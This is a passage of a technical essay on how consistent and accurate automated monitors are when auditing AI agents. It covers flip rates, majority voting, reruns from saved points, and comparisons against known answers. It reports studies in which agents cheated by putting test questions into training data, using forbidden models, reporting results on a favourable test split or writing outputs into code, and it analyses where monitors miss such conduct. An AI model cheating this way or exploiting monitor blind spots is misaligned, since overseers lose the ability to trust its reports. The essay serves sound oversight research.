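The choice of monitor explains only part of the range. *Reliability without Validity* reports that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with its own majority verdict in 2.5 per cent of judgments on MT-Bench and 6.1 per cent on JudgeBench. The rate was 13.3 per cent on Yagubyan's questions. The studies used different settings, but the items being judged probably matter a great deal.

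One reason is that when two answers are similar, a small change in how either is scored can flip almost any verdict. Yagubyan also had his judges score each answer separately from 1 to 10. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, and repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If a monitor flagged answers that scored below 7, noise of this size would rarely change the verdict on an answer near 9. But a judge picking the better of two answers has to detect a difference that averaged only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, less than the noise in a single score.

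Monitors are no more consistent when they judge one output at a time than when they compare two. When Ayyagari had Gemini repeatedly score single answers to the opening questions in MT-Bench, Gemini changed its score at least once on 11.4 per cent of the answers, nearly as often as it changed its choice between two answers on Arena-Hard. Such a change alters the verdict only if the score crosses the threshold.

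Verdicts also change more often on borderline cases than on clear ones. Yagubyan's judges rarely changed their verdicts on knowledge questions or role-play and changed them more often on coding, writing and reasoning, but each category had only two to four questions, so the pattern could be chance. He also reports flip rates of 2.9 per cent for "easy" questions and 23.6 per cent for "hard" ones, though this contrast is partly circular because he defined hard questions as those with a flip rate of at least 10 per cent.

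Ayyagari's study offers a cleaner comparison. MT-Bench follows each opening question with a second request, such as revising the previous answer, and his judges received the second request without the first. Gemini changed its score on 17.7 per cent of these follow-up items, compared with 11.4 per cent of the opening questions. Missing context seems to make a case borderline even if the output itself is not. The same could happen in an audit if the monitor receives an agent's final report without the instructions the agent was following.

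An auditor therefore cannot safely use a baseline from another study. Suppose verdicts on an agent's fresh runs flip 12 per cent of the time. Subtracting Haiku's 0.2 per cent would attribute nearly all of this to the agent, while subtracting Sonnet 4.5's 9.7 per cent would attribute only about 2 points to it. The right baseline comes from re-judging a sample of the agent's own runs with the monitor, instructions and threshold that the audit will use.

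### What majority voting can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for monitor noise is to judge a run several times and keep the majority verdict. In the running example, the monitor flags a misbehaving run 90 per cent of the time. A majority of three judgments flags it 97.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy on proper runs improves equally, so the same-output flip rate drops from 18 to 5.4 per cent. With eleven judgments, the flip rate is below 0.1 per cent.

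Agreement improves much more slowly for close calls. If the monitor flags a run 45 per cent of the time, two single verdicts differ in 49.5 per cent of cases. Two majority verdicts still differ in about 46 per cent of cases when each is based on eleven judgments, and in about 26 per cent when each is based on 101. For such a run, reporting that the monitor flagged it in six of eleven judgments is more informative than giving only the majority verdict.

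Yagubyan found a similar pattern. On average, a single judgment matched the majority verdict of all 50 in 86.6 per cent of cases. Taking the majority of three judgments raised agreement to about 90 per cent, and taking the majority of eleven raised it to 95 per cent. But the 15 least stable questions needed 15 judgments to reach 90 per cent and did not reach 95 per cent even with 50. In the overclaiming study, single verdicts matched the majority 97.7 per cent of the time, so voting would have changed few of them.

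Voting works best against occasional slips, so it helps to know whether a dissenting verdict is a slip or a reasonable reading of a close case. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports judging each fixed response five times and using a second model to assess whether the judge's written critique supports its verdict. This second check could help tell the two apart, because a "flagged" verdict is probably a slip if the critique describes no problem.

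If the monitor usually misjudges a run, taking a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more likely. For example, if the monitor flags a run with well-hidden misbehaviour 30 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven judgments would flag it only 8 per cent of the time. An auditor who worries most about missed misbehaviour could instead investigate any run that receives at least one flag. But in the running example, applying this rule to three judgments would raise the share of proper runs flagged from 10 to 27 per cent.

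Taking a majority vote also does not remove influences that affect every judgment in the same way. Yagubyan's two judges each voted 50 times on every one of the 29 questions, and their majorities disagreed on 7. In a smaller test, he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict from 20 votes changed in 5 of 20 cases. In some of those 5, the votes were probably close to even, so the majority might have changed without the rewording.

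Judging the same output again also doesn't remove variation in the agent's behavior. In the running example, taking the majority of three judgments lowers the fresh-run flip rate only from 44.9 to 42.9 per cent, because the agent misbehaves in only one of the two runs in 42 per cent of pairs.

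## Running the agent again and auditing the new outputs

Bertran and colleagues and two teams that build agent benchmarks each audited many fresh runs of the same agents on the same tasks. None of them published the share of verdicts that change between fresh runs (the flip rate), so the flip rates below are calculated from the pass rates and variances they did publish. The best-supported figures are for twelve voice agents. For a typical one, the verdicts on two runs of the same task differ about a quarter of the time.

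### One audit for each run

Bertran and colleagues audited 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them, or 67 per cent. They do not report auditing any run more than once, so their exclusion rates are flag rates that mix variation in the agent with noise in the monitor.

Two runs picked at random from the whole set would get different verdicts 44 per cent of the time. The two runs usually come from different models, prompts or datasets, so they are rarely repeats of the same setup. The paper gives an exclusion rate for each of the 20 combinations of its four models and five prompts. Applying the flip-rate formula within each combination lowers the average to 34 per cent, so about ten of the 44 percentage points came from mixing different agents.

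Each of these rates pools three datasets, which can only raise the flip rate calculated from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the neutral prompt had 29 per cent of its runs excluded. The flip rate, meaning how often two repeats of the same task get different verdicts, would be 41 per cent if the exclusions were spread evenly across the datasets, but only 7.5 per cent if they all fell on one. The table gives both limits for five combinations of model and prompt, on the assumption that each dataset supplied a third of the runs.

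| Model | Prompt | Runs excluded | Possible fresh-run flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hypothesis is plausible | 3% | 5.5–5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Neutral | 5% | 8.5–9.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Neutral | 29% | 7.5–41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Maximise the support | 48% | 16–50% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Maximise the support | 84% | 17–27% |

When Ayyagari had the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare pairs of chatbot answers, it changed its verdict on 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs. Noise of that size could account for every changed verdict in the first two rows and for the lower limit in the third, but not for a rate near 41 per cent.

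Comparing rows is more informative because the monitor and the datasets stay the same while the prompt changes. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis instead of analysing it neutrally, its exclusion rate rose from 5 to 48 per cent. Most of that rise presumably reflects changes in the agent's behaviour. But the monitor read the full conversation, and if that included the instructions, they could have made it more likely to exclude the same analysis.

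The results with different prompts also show that a flip rate says little about an agent's conduct. Qwen3 Coder had 29 per cent of its runs excluded with the neutral prompt and 84 per cent with the most aggressive one. Its highest possible flip rate fell from 41 to 27 per cent, because the monitor now flagged it nearly every time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change of prompt raised the highest possible rate from 9.5 to 50 per cent.

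The monitor's prompt requires it to give 0 out of 10 on every criterion if it cannot find the results that the agent claims to have produced. This rule probably makes its verdicts sensitive to minor differences between runs. For example, the agent might fit the same statistical model in two runs but print the estimate before writing it up in only one of them. The run with the printout could get good marks and the other all zeros. An auditor would be right to attribute this difference to the agent, but the marks would differ much more than the agent's conduct did.

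The verdict can also stay the same while the work changes a great deal. In one dataset, on television news and political views, the estimates from runs that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive, so two runs can both pass with effects in opposite directions.

How much the runs differ depends partly on how many choices the task leaves to the agent. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the football referees, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's own. Tighter instructions would probably also make the monitor's verdicts vary less, at least where it objects to choices that the instructions now settle, but the paper does not report exclusion rates for this test.

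### Five runs of every task

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) provide data that avoid the pooling problem. They tested 12 voice agents, which handle telephone calls, on 213 tasks such as rebooking a flight or resolving an IT problem. Each agent attempted every task five times. A second automated system played the caller, with a fixed goal and a decision tree for choosing among the agent's offers.

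Each call received an accuracy verdict and passed only if it met three conditions. A program had to find that the agent had left the company's database in exactly the right state. A language model had to judge that the agent had kept to its instructions, the company's policies and the information it had received. A second model, which can process audio, had to judge that the agent had spoken nearly everything correctly, especially names, codes and amounts.

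The researchers publish three averages for each agent, which together limit how the five verdicts on a task can have split. An agent based on GPT-5.4 passed 50.4 per cent of its runs and passed 80.9 per cent of the tasks at least once, so it failed the other 19.1 per cent every time. The third average, taken over each task's pass rate raised to the fifth power, was 21.7 per cent. A task that the agent always passed contributes 1 to this average, so the agent can have passed every run on at most 21.7 per cent of tasks. It therefore passed some runs and failed others on at least 59 per cent of tasks.

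Among five verdicts, 40 per cent of the pairs differ in a four-to-one split and 60 per cent in a three-to-two split. Every combination of splits that fits all three averages gives this agent a fresh-run flip rate between 30 and 37 per cent. The same calculation for the other eleven agents gives ranges from 12–16 per cent (GPT-Realtime-mini) to 32–40 per cent (an agent in which Gemini 3 Flash listens to the caller's audio directly). GPT-Realtime-mini's range is the lowest mainly because it passed only 16 per cent of its runs, which limits how often its verdicts can differ.

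Another analysis in the paper can be used to check these figures. Bogavelli and colleagues repeatedly picked a random subset of the five runs for each task and recorded how much an agent's overall pass rate moved. With one run per task, the 95 per cent interval was 8.5 percentage points wide for the median agent. After correcting for each pick coming from only five runs, that width corresponds to a flip rate of about 25 per cent, close to the middle of the twelve ranges, which is about 24 per cent. An agent's overall pass rate can therefore stay within four or five points of its usual value even though a quarter of the individual verdicts change.

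The flip rate also depends heavily on what the verdict is about. Each call received a separate verdict on the caller's experience, which covers timing, brevity and whether the conversation made progress. The Gemini 3 Flash agent with the highest flip rate for accuracy (32–40 per cent) had a flip rate of zero for experience on the same recordings, because it did not pass that verdict in any of its 1,065 runs. Its timing score averaged 0.02, against a pass mark of 0.8.

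### Separating the run from the monitor

If a quarter of the verdicts changed, that would mean little if the monitor also changed that many when judging the same outputs again. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), one model, Luna, changed 6 to 7 per cent of its decisions when its input was edited, but repeated draws within a single condition disagreed just as often.

For four of their agents, Bogavelli and colleagues had the monitors judge every run three times. They then divided the variance in the scores into differences between tasks, between runs of the same task, and between judgments of the same run. For every agent and every criterion that a model judged, differences between runs accounted for more of the variance (40.4 to 80.4 per cent) than differences between repeated judgments (5.5 to 37.5 per cent).

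The ratio of variance from runs to variance from judgments varied widely by criterion. It was between 2.2 and 4.7 for whether the agent kept to its instructions and policies, the criterion closest to an ordinary post-hoc audit. It was only 1.1 to 1.6 for brevity, and about 9 to 12 for whether the system transcribed the caller's names and codes correctly. The transcription ratio is probably so high because a monitor has little to interpret when it compares two strings of characters.

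These ratios describe scores rather than verdicts. The agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.78 on brevity, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the pass mark is 0.5. The monitor contributes more than a third of the variance in these scores, but this will bring very few calls close to failing.

Averages can also hide uneven variation across tasks. On human-resources calls, the faithfulness scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live varied about three times as much between runs as between judgments. But the researchers tested whether this held for most individual tasks and found no evidence that it did. A minority of tasks whose outcomes changed a lot between runs probably produced most of the difference. An auditor who re-runs only a handful of tasks could easily miss these, or happen to pick several.

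Not all of the variance between runs comes from the agent. The simulated caller is itself a language model with a synthetic voice, and it may phrase a request differently on each call. The paper acknowledges that variation in the caller can be mistaken for variation in the agent. To limit this problem, the researchers had automated judges check every call, and they discarded and repeated those in which the caller had made an error, about 12 per cent of calls for the four agents they examined. This removes the caller's errors but not ordinary differences in wording. The company's software responded to the agent's commands in a fixed way, so it added no variation.

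### When a program gives the verdict

Monitor noise disappears if a program with a fixed rule replaces the language model as the monitor. The database check in *EVA-Bench*, for example, computes a short fingerprint of the database at the end of the call and compares it with the fingerprint of the correct result. The same final state always gets the same verdict, so every flip must come from a difference between the runs.

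This check's fresh-run flip rate is twice the variance between runs, or 19 to 31 per cent for the four agents. The table compares the check with the full accuracy verdict, which adds the two conditions that models judge.

| Model in the agent | Runs that pass the database check | Flip rate of the check | Runs that pass on accuracy | Flip rate of the accuracy verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 19% | 47% | 21–26% |
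| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 25% | 40% | 28–35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 47% | 29% | 29% | 20–25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 31% | 23% | 23–27% |

Adding conditions judged by language models lowered every agent's pass rate. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate moved further below 50 per cent, where disagreement between runs is less likely, so their verdicts became steadier. For GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemma 4 31B, it moved closer to 50 per cent, and their verdicts flipped more often.

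The database check also shows that pooling tasks can inflate a flip rate. Differences between tasks make up 33 to 47 per cent of the variance, so a calculation that ignored them would overstate the flip rate by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. If the same held for the football audit and its companions, the 41 per cent flip rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 would fall to between 22 and 27 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because those rates pool three datasets rather than 213 tasks.

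A fixed rule makes attribution easier, but it measures less than most auditors want to know. The program fails a call if the database differs at all from the correct state, whether the agent cancelled the wrong flight or made one unnecessary but harmless change. It also passes an agent that misquoted a fee to the caller but reached the correct state. A fixed test suits the two Django runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, because the auditor wants to know whether the code works. It is much harder to write a rule for whether an agent hid something or exceeded its instructions.

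### Why three repeats of a total say little

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) also repeated both the runs and the judgments, but they report only how much the totals changed. Their agents use photographs, documents and more than 500 software tools to carry out requests from a simulated user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads each run and passes it only if it meets five criteria, including that the agent completed the task and caused no side effects.

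The researchers ran two agents three times on the whole benchmark, with a new environment and a new simulated user each time. The share of tasks passed had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6. They then had the monitor judge a fixed set of runs three times, and the standard deviations were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for KIMI 2.6. They label GPT-5.4 by its reasoning setting in the first test and by its code interface in the second, but these are probably the same set-up, since the code interface was the default.

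With the benchmark's 258 tasks, these figures convert into the following flip rates. (The published re-judging percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 265 instead, which would change the results by no more than 0.2 points.)

| Agent | Fresh runs | Same runs judged again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| KIMI 2.6 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The figures for KIMI 2.6 cannot both be right. Verdicts on fresh runs should flip at least as often as repeated verdicts on the same run, because each fresh run also gets a fresh judgment. The discrepancy probably arises because three totals are far too few to estimate a variance. If the totals are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4's fresh-run flip rate runs from about 2 per cent to above 50 per cent, the highest rate possible.

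The data would support a much better estimate. Going by the percentages, the monitor passed GPT-5.4 on 110, 115 and 113 of the 258 tasks in its three judgments. The rise from 110 to 115 could mean that five verdicts changed, or that 55 did, with 30 changing from fail to pass and 25 from pass to fail. Comparing the verdicts task by task would show how many changed, and the three judgments of each task provide 774 pairs to compare.

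Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of variation are small and don't change the order of the models in the repeated runs. The figures are reasonable evidence for comparing models, but much weaker evidence about whether a single verdict would stay the same if the agent were run again. They also don't show that these agents are more consistent than the voice agents.

There may still be a real difference between the two benchmarks. A voice agent can mishear one letter of a booking code and fail a call it would otherwise have handled correctly. In *EVA-Bench*, agents that transcribed names and codes more accurately also completed more tasks. An agent that reads typed messages cannot mishear a code, although it can misread a photograph.

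The flip rate also depends on the choice of tasks. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks that each set two values against each other. A language model scores how far the agent's behaviour served each value, and comparing the two scores shows which one the agent favoured. An agent without a settled preference would favour each value in about half its runs, so even a perfect monitor would produce a flip rate close to 50 per cent. On tasks with one obviously acceptable course of action, the same monitor's verdict on the same agent might almost never change.

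### Repeating only part of a run

In a fresh run, everything can vary at once. To investigate where the variation enters, researchers can hold part of the run fixed, and what they can learn depends on which part they choose.

| What the researcher repeats | What can change the verdict | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment only | Monitor noise | What the agent would do next time |
| The run, judged once | The agent, its surroundings and the monitor | How much each contributes |
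| The run, judged several times | The same three | How much of the run's part is due to the surroundings |
| The run, checked by a program | The agent and its surroundings | What a language-model monitor would decide |
| The run, with the same random seed | Rounding, any draws the seed does not control, the surroundings and the monitor | The effect of changing the seed |
| The run from a saved point onwards | The agent's later choices, its surroundings and the monitor | The effect of its earlier choices |

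*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) includes an example of reruns that differed despite using the same random seeds. It studies a system that proposes several pipelines and reports one of them. Two parts of the experiment, run separately, happened to use identical settings and the same three seeds. Their results differed enough that the researchers treat any difference below 11.4 per cent in the volume of claims as too small to interpret. This figure measures how much the system claimed, not how often a verdict changed. Still, it shows that auditors need to measure how much same-seed reruns vary before they attribute a difference to a change in the agent.

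Restarting the agent from a saved point separates early causes from late ones. The investigator copies a run up to some moment, lets the agent finish it several times, and has the monitor judge each ending. Suppose that in the running example, the agent finds a file missing in 40 per cent of its runs, and that it misbehaves in 60 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of the others. It still misbehaves in 30 per cent of all runs, so the fresh-run flip rate remains 44.9 per cent.

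If the investigator saves every run just after the agent has looked for the file and has the agent finish each one twice, the two verdicts will differ 37.2 per cent of the time. Re-judging a single finished run gives 18 per cent. The fresh-run flip rate therefore has three parts:

- 18.0 points come from the monitor.
- 19.2 points come from what the agent does after looking for the file.
- 7.7 points come from whether the file was there.

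An ordinary comparison of fresh runs would count the last part as agent variation, although a file may be missing without anyone having chosen that. An investigator can isolate this part only by saving the run at the right moment. If the run were saved before the search for the file, this part couldn't be separated from the agent's later behaviour.

This division holds only if the saved points are a fair sample of the agent's runs. Investigators are more likely to choose a point because something interesting happened there. If they restarted only the runs with a missing file, the verdicts would differ 48.7 per cent of the time, which is more than for fresh runs. If they restarted only the other runs, the verdicts would differ 29.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct for their own starting point, but neither measures how often the verdicts would differ in normal use, which also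 depends on how often the agent reaches each point.

The later the saved point, the less the agent can change. If only the final report remains to be written, rerunning the agent can change only the report's wording. This would be a useful test for the file-reviewing agents in the overclaiming study, because if the verdict flipped between reports on identical work, the cause could only be the agent's description of that work or the monitor.

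When an agent has acted on the world, an investigator who reruns it from a given point has to restore the files, databases and open programs to their state at that point, along with the text of the run. Otherwise the agent may try to delete a file that it deleted after that point in the first run, and the monitor will be auditing confusion that the investigator caused.

Some analyses recompute a past decision without running anything again. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* reports how often the system would have chosen a different pipeline if its internal checker had not influenced the choice. The researchers also call this a flip rate, but they point out that it comes from choosing again among existing pipelines. Without the checker, the search would also have proposed different pipelines, and only a new run could show which ones.

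## Stability and correctness compared against known answers

A monitor that returns the same verdict every time may be consistently right or consistently wrong. But if it judges one run twice and returns different verdicts, one of them must be wrong, provided the run has a single correct verdict. A monitor's error rate is therefore at least half its same-output flip rate. In the running example, the flip rate is 18 per cent, so at least 9 per cent of verdicts must be wrong. The actual error rate is 10 per cent.

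A low flip rate doesn't limit how often a monitor can be wrong. Suppose a monitor flags one innocent run 1 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent of the time. Its flip rate is about 2 per cent on both, even though it is nearly always right about the first and wrong about the second. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the monitor, such as human review, planted errors or simulated outcomes.

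The half-the-flip-rate rule also fails for fresh runs, where two different verdicts can both be right because the agent behaved differently.

### Rules that repeat their mistakes

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five public benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites, business software and desktop computers. The audit found that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3 per cent, were wrong (95 per cent interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was impossible or the environment had blocked the agent.

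Scripts, not language models, issued all of these verdicts. A script might compare the agent's answer with a stored one, or the machine's final state with the expected state. Because a script applies a fixed rule, it should always give the same verdict on the same output, which would make its same-output flip rate zero, but the researchers did not repeat the judgments or the runs. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on two others. If all five sets of scripts are perfectly consistent, consistency cannot explain why their error rates differ.

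Some of these errors would survive fresh runs too. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. Every agent will fail it on every attempt, so both flip rates are zero even though the verdict doesn't measure the agent's ability. Other errors depend on what the agent does. One agent correctly picked out the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker failed it. A fresh run might phrase the same answer in a way the checker accepts.

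This study uses language models only to audit the scripts. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7 per cent of all runs, with a kappa of 0.71. On the 104 harder runs, the kappa between a model and a human group was only 0.19 to 0.32, and the share of benchmark verdicts that a reviewer called wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent. The "known answers" are therefore approximate. They also cover only recorded failures, so the audit cannot measure how often the scripts pass an agent that failed.

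When the researchers removed the screenshots from the records, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. Part of this could be random variation in the monitors, since nobody measured how often these models change their verdicts on unchanged records. But both models found fewer wrongly rejected runs without the screenshots (8 instead of 14, and 6 instead of 10), which suggests the missing evidence mattered.

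### High agreement when one answer dominates

Another fixed rule performed poorly despite a high rate of agreement with human labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. A program then labelled each transcript according to whether the agent had verified a result, counting it as verification whenever the agent sent the calculator the same expression again.

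One of the researchers reviewed some of the transcripts and agreed with the program on 67 of 81 labels, or 82.7 per cent. They disagreed on 12 transcripts in which only the program marked a verification and two in which only the reviewer did.

| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Program: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| All | 6 | 75 | 81 |

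A program that always answered "not verified" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 transcripts, or 92.6 per cent. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which is 75.8 per cent given how often the program and the reviewer each used the two labels. The program's actual agreement was 6.9 percentage points higher, out of a possible 24.2, which gives a kappa of 0.29. The program was right in only 4 of the 16 cases where it reported a verification.

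Nearly all the errors occur because the program counts any repeated calculation as a check, even when an agent is stuck in a loop and isn't checking anything. Running the program again on the same transcripts would reproduce all 14 disagreements.

The reviewer chose the transcripts and could see the program's labels, so Adeniji and colleagues also had two people label 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the program's labels. The program's kappa was 0.28 with one annotator and −0.18 with the other. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.29, so the program's low agreement with them is partly due to people disagreeing about what counts as verifying a result.

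In the same study, two agents attempted hundreds of the problems twice under identical conditions, at temperature 0, and a program checked their final answers. The verdict on correctness changed between attempts for 1.0 per cent of questions with Mistral-Large-3 and 7.9 per cent with gpt-oss-20b. Yet their accuracy was almost the same, at 87.0 and 87.4 per cent (Mistral's figure excludes the one-third of its runs that ended in server errors). If the repeated questions were typical, about 96 per cent of Mistral's wrong answers would be wrong again on a second attempt, against about 69 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Running Mistral again would therefore reveal very few of its errors, although it makes about as many as gpt-oss-20b.

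### A monitor that reacts to the same defect every time

A steady verdict can also be correct but of little use. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an early version of a system that helps accountants look for liabilities missing from a company's books. The system processed 120 bundles of synthetic documents in 220 runs. The researchers had planted five types of error in the documents, at four levels of difficulty, so they knew what a good monitor should find.

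Steadiness was measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a monitor's output divided by its mean. It was 0.02 for monitors that looked for problems within a single run. It was 0.00 for a monitor that checked how the parts of the system fitted together, because every run had the same connection fault. Monitors that compared each run with the others were far less steady, at 1.25.

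The steady monitors were right that the system had defects. But an auditor could not use their output to identify the runs with planted errors, because the system's own defects hid those errors and made runs with and without them look the same. In the terms of the running example, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate were about equal, and no number of repeated judgments would have separated them.

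The less steady monitors seem to have been more useful in one respect, since about a quarter of their findings reached the second-highest level of severity, while the within-run monitors' findings were all minor. Boston and colleagues conclude that a team should repair such defects before it expects monitors to find errors in particular tasks. Their evidence comes from one synthetic test with known defects, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It does give a reason to plant some errors and see whether a steady monitor's output changes at all before trusting it.

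### Records that leave out the deciding fact

The monitors discussed so far could in principle have done better with the same records. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) examines cases in which no monitor could. An agent proposes a change, such as a new rule for who may access a service, and an auditor must approve or reject it from the records available beforehand. The paper compares two scenarios in which those records are identical. The change stays safe in one scenario but later harms a small group of users in the other, because of something the records don't contain.

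Suppose an auditor receives the same input whether a change is harmful or safe. Its procedure then has the same probabilities in both cases: p of approving the change, q of rejecting it and r of declining to decide. It is wrong with probability p if the change is harmful and q if the change is safe. Since p + q = 1 − r, either p or q must be at least (1 − r)/2. A procedure that declines to decide 20 per cent of the time is therefore wrong at least 40 per cent of the time in one of the two cases.

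The flip rate can't distinguish the two worlds either, because it depends only on p, q and r. A procedure that always approves has a flip rate of zero in both worlds and is always wrong in the harmful one. Adding randomness would create flips, but at the same rate in both worlds.

Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of worlds, covering access rules, schedules and shared servers, and followed each pair through 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 records matched exactly within their pairs, and nine decision procedures made the same choices in both worlds when given the same random draws. This confirms that the pairs work as intended, but it cannot show how often real audits face this problem, because the researchers built the pairs to be indistinguishable.

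The researchers also tested a monitor that counts harmful outcomes among users after the change. With 20,000 attempted observations per case, it met their standard for correct decisions in all 272 safe cases and all 272 harmful ones. In a second test, it reached reliable decisions within the same limit under only four of 18 combinations of conditions. One reason is that rare groups provide few observations. A group that makes up 2 per cent of users provides only about 400 of the 20,000, even if none go missing.

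These observations are a different kind of evidence from fresh runs of the agent. A fresh run that leaves the same type of record can omit the same fact, so judging more such runs would increase confidence without adding information.

### Monitors tested on known cheating

Some monitors are both stable and mostly right. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored 91 runs in which agents had ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a test. For 90 of the runs, the benchmark's own auditors had ruled on whether the agent had put test questions into the training data or used a forbidden model. The monitor had no access to these rulings.

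The monitor uses a language model to extract quotations from the record and answer narrow questions about them, such as whether an action breaks a particular rule. The model answers each question three times, and the monitor uses the majority answer. A program checks that every quotation appears in the record. A run counts as flagged if the monitor finds at least one instance of cheating.

The monitor flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had ruled to be cheating, and its verdicts on all 11 stayed the same when it scored them again. The record of the remaining run did not include the script that would have exposed the cheating, so the miss is a real example of the limit that Behera and Payal describe. With only 11 runs, the detection rate could plausibly be from 59 to nearly 100 per cent, and the flip rate could be as high as about 24 per cent even though no verdicts flipped.

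The verdicts were also stable because the monitor found a median of three instances of cheating per flagged cheating run, and one is enough for a flag. It could miss an instance on the second reading without changing the verdict. The verdict can change much more easily when a run has only one doubtful instance.

Published scores can be used to calculate the maximum number of verdicts that flipped in a wider set of runs. A clean run scores 1 and a run with one instance scores 0.5, so a flipped verdict changes the score by at least 0.5. When the monitor judged 40 records twice, the scores differed by 0.09 on average, so at most 7 verdicts flipped. For 35 pairs of fresh runs by the same agent, the average difference was 0.14, so at most 10 flipped. The actual numbers could be much lower, because other changes, such as from two instances to three, also add to these averages.

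Accuracy also depends on how often the monitor flags runs that did not cheat. It flagged 23 of the 91 runs, including 12 or 13 of the 79 that the auditors had cleared (one run has no ruling). These are not necessarily false alarms, because Shi and colleagues also count repeating an experiment with different random seeds and keeping the best result as cheating, which the auditors' ruling did not cover. Still, more than half of the flags would be irrelevant to an auditor who cared only about contaminated data or forbidden models.

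### Full agreement when no run is flagged

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to improve scientific models and had an auditing agent check every run for misconduct. It flagged none. Three different agents then re-audited half of each coding agent's runs, and every verdict agreed. The re-audit measured agreement between monitors on the same runs. It did not test whether one monitor would repeat its own verdict on the same run, or how much the coding agents' behavior would vary if they were run again.

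By itself, the agreement is weak evidence that the auditors can detect cheating, because three auditors that called every run clean without reading it would agree just as well. Kappa is undefined here, because when no auditor flags anything, the agreement expected by chance is 100 per cent and the formula divides zero by zero. The result is some evidence against frequent false alarms, and human reviewers agreed with the auditors on a sample of the clean runs. But if the agents didn't cheat, these runs can't be used to measure how often the auditors miss cheating.

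In an earlier pilot, the researchers gave an agent 12 tasks with the original scientific code and data, and found severe cheating on five. For example, the agent reported results on a favourable part of the test set or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. Auditors built on models from three companies flagged every known case in these runs. This shows that the auditors do not always answer "clean", which makes their later agreement much more meaningful.

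How much this result shows depends on the cases. If the five tasks count as five independent tests, a perfect score is still compatible with a detection rate of about 55 per cent. The pilot cases were also severe, and people had already noticed them. The test therefore excluded cheating that people had overlooked, which is probably harder for the auditors to detect too.

The clean runs may reflect precautions taken after the pilot as well as the auditors' judgment. Zhong and colleagues moved the test data out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent compute the scores, which removed most of the opportunities the pilot agent had used.

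### Inconsistency between runs as a sign of failure

A stable verdict isn't necessarily right, but instability might still be a sign that something is wrong. The most direct evidence for this comes from studying the agents themselves. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several documents. A program compared the answers with reference answers, so the study measures disagreement between fresh runs and involves no language-model monitor.

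The agent was 82 to 87 per cent accurate, depending on the model, on questions where it took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65 per cent accurate where it took four or more. Mehta also used inconsistency to predict whether the agent's most common answer to a question was wrong, and measured the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure shows more inconsistency than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Inconsistency scored between 0.62 and 0.78 across the four models.

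These scores mean quite different things in practice. The published figures imply the following counts for the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

| Model | AUROC | Questions with a warning | Warnings that were right | Failures without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 43 of 200 | 31 | 26 of 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 88 of 200 | 21 | 12 of 33 |

Warnings were right nearly three times in four for Gemini but only about one time in four for Claude. The result for Claude is not much better than picking questions at random, since Claude failed on about one question in six. The study reports the measure of inconsistency that worked best for each model (action sequences for Gemini and the spread of answers for Claude), so the scores would probably be somewhat lower on new tasks.

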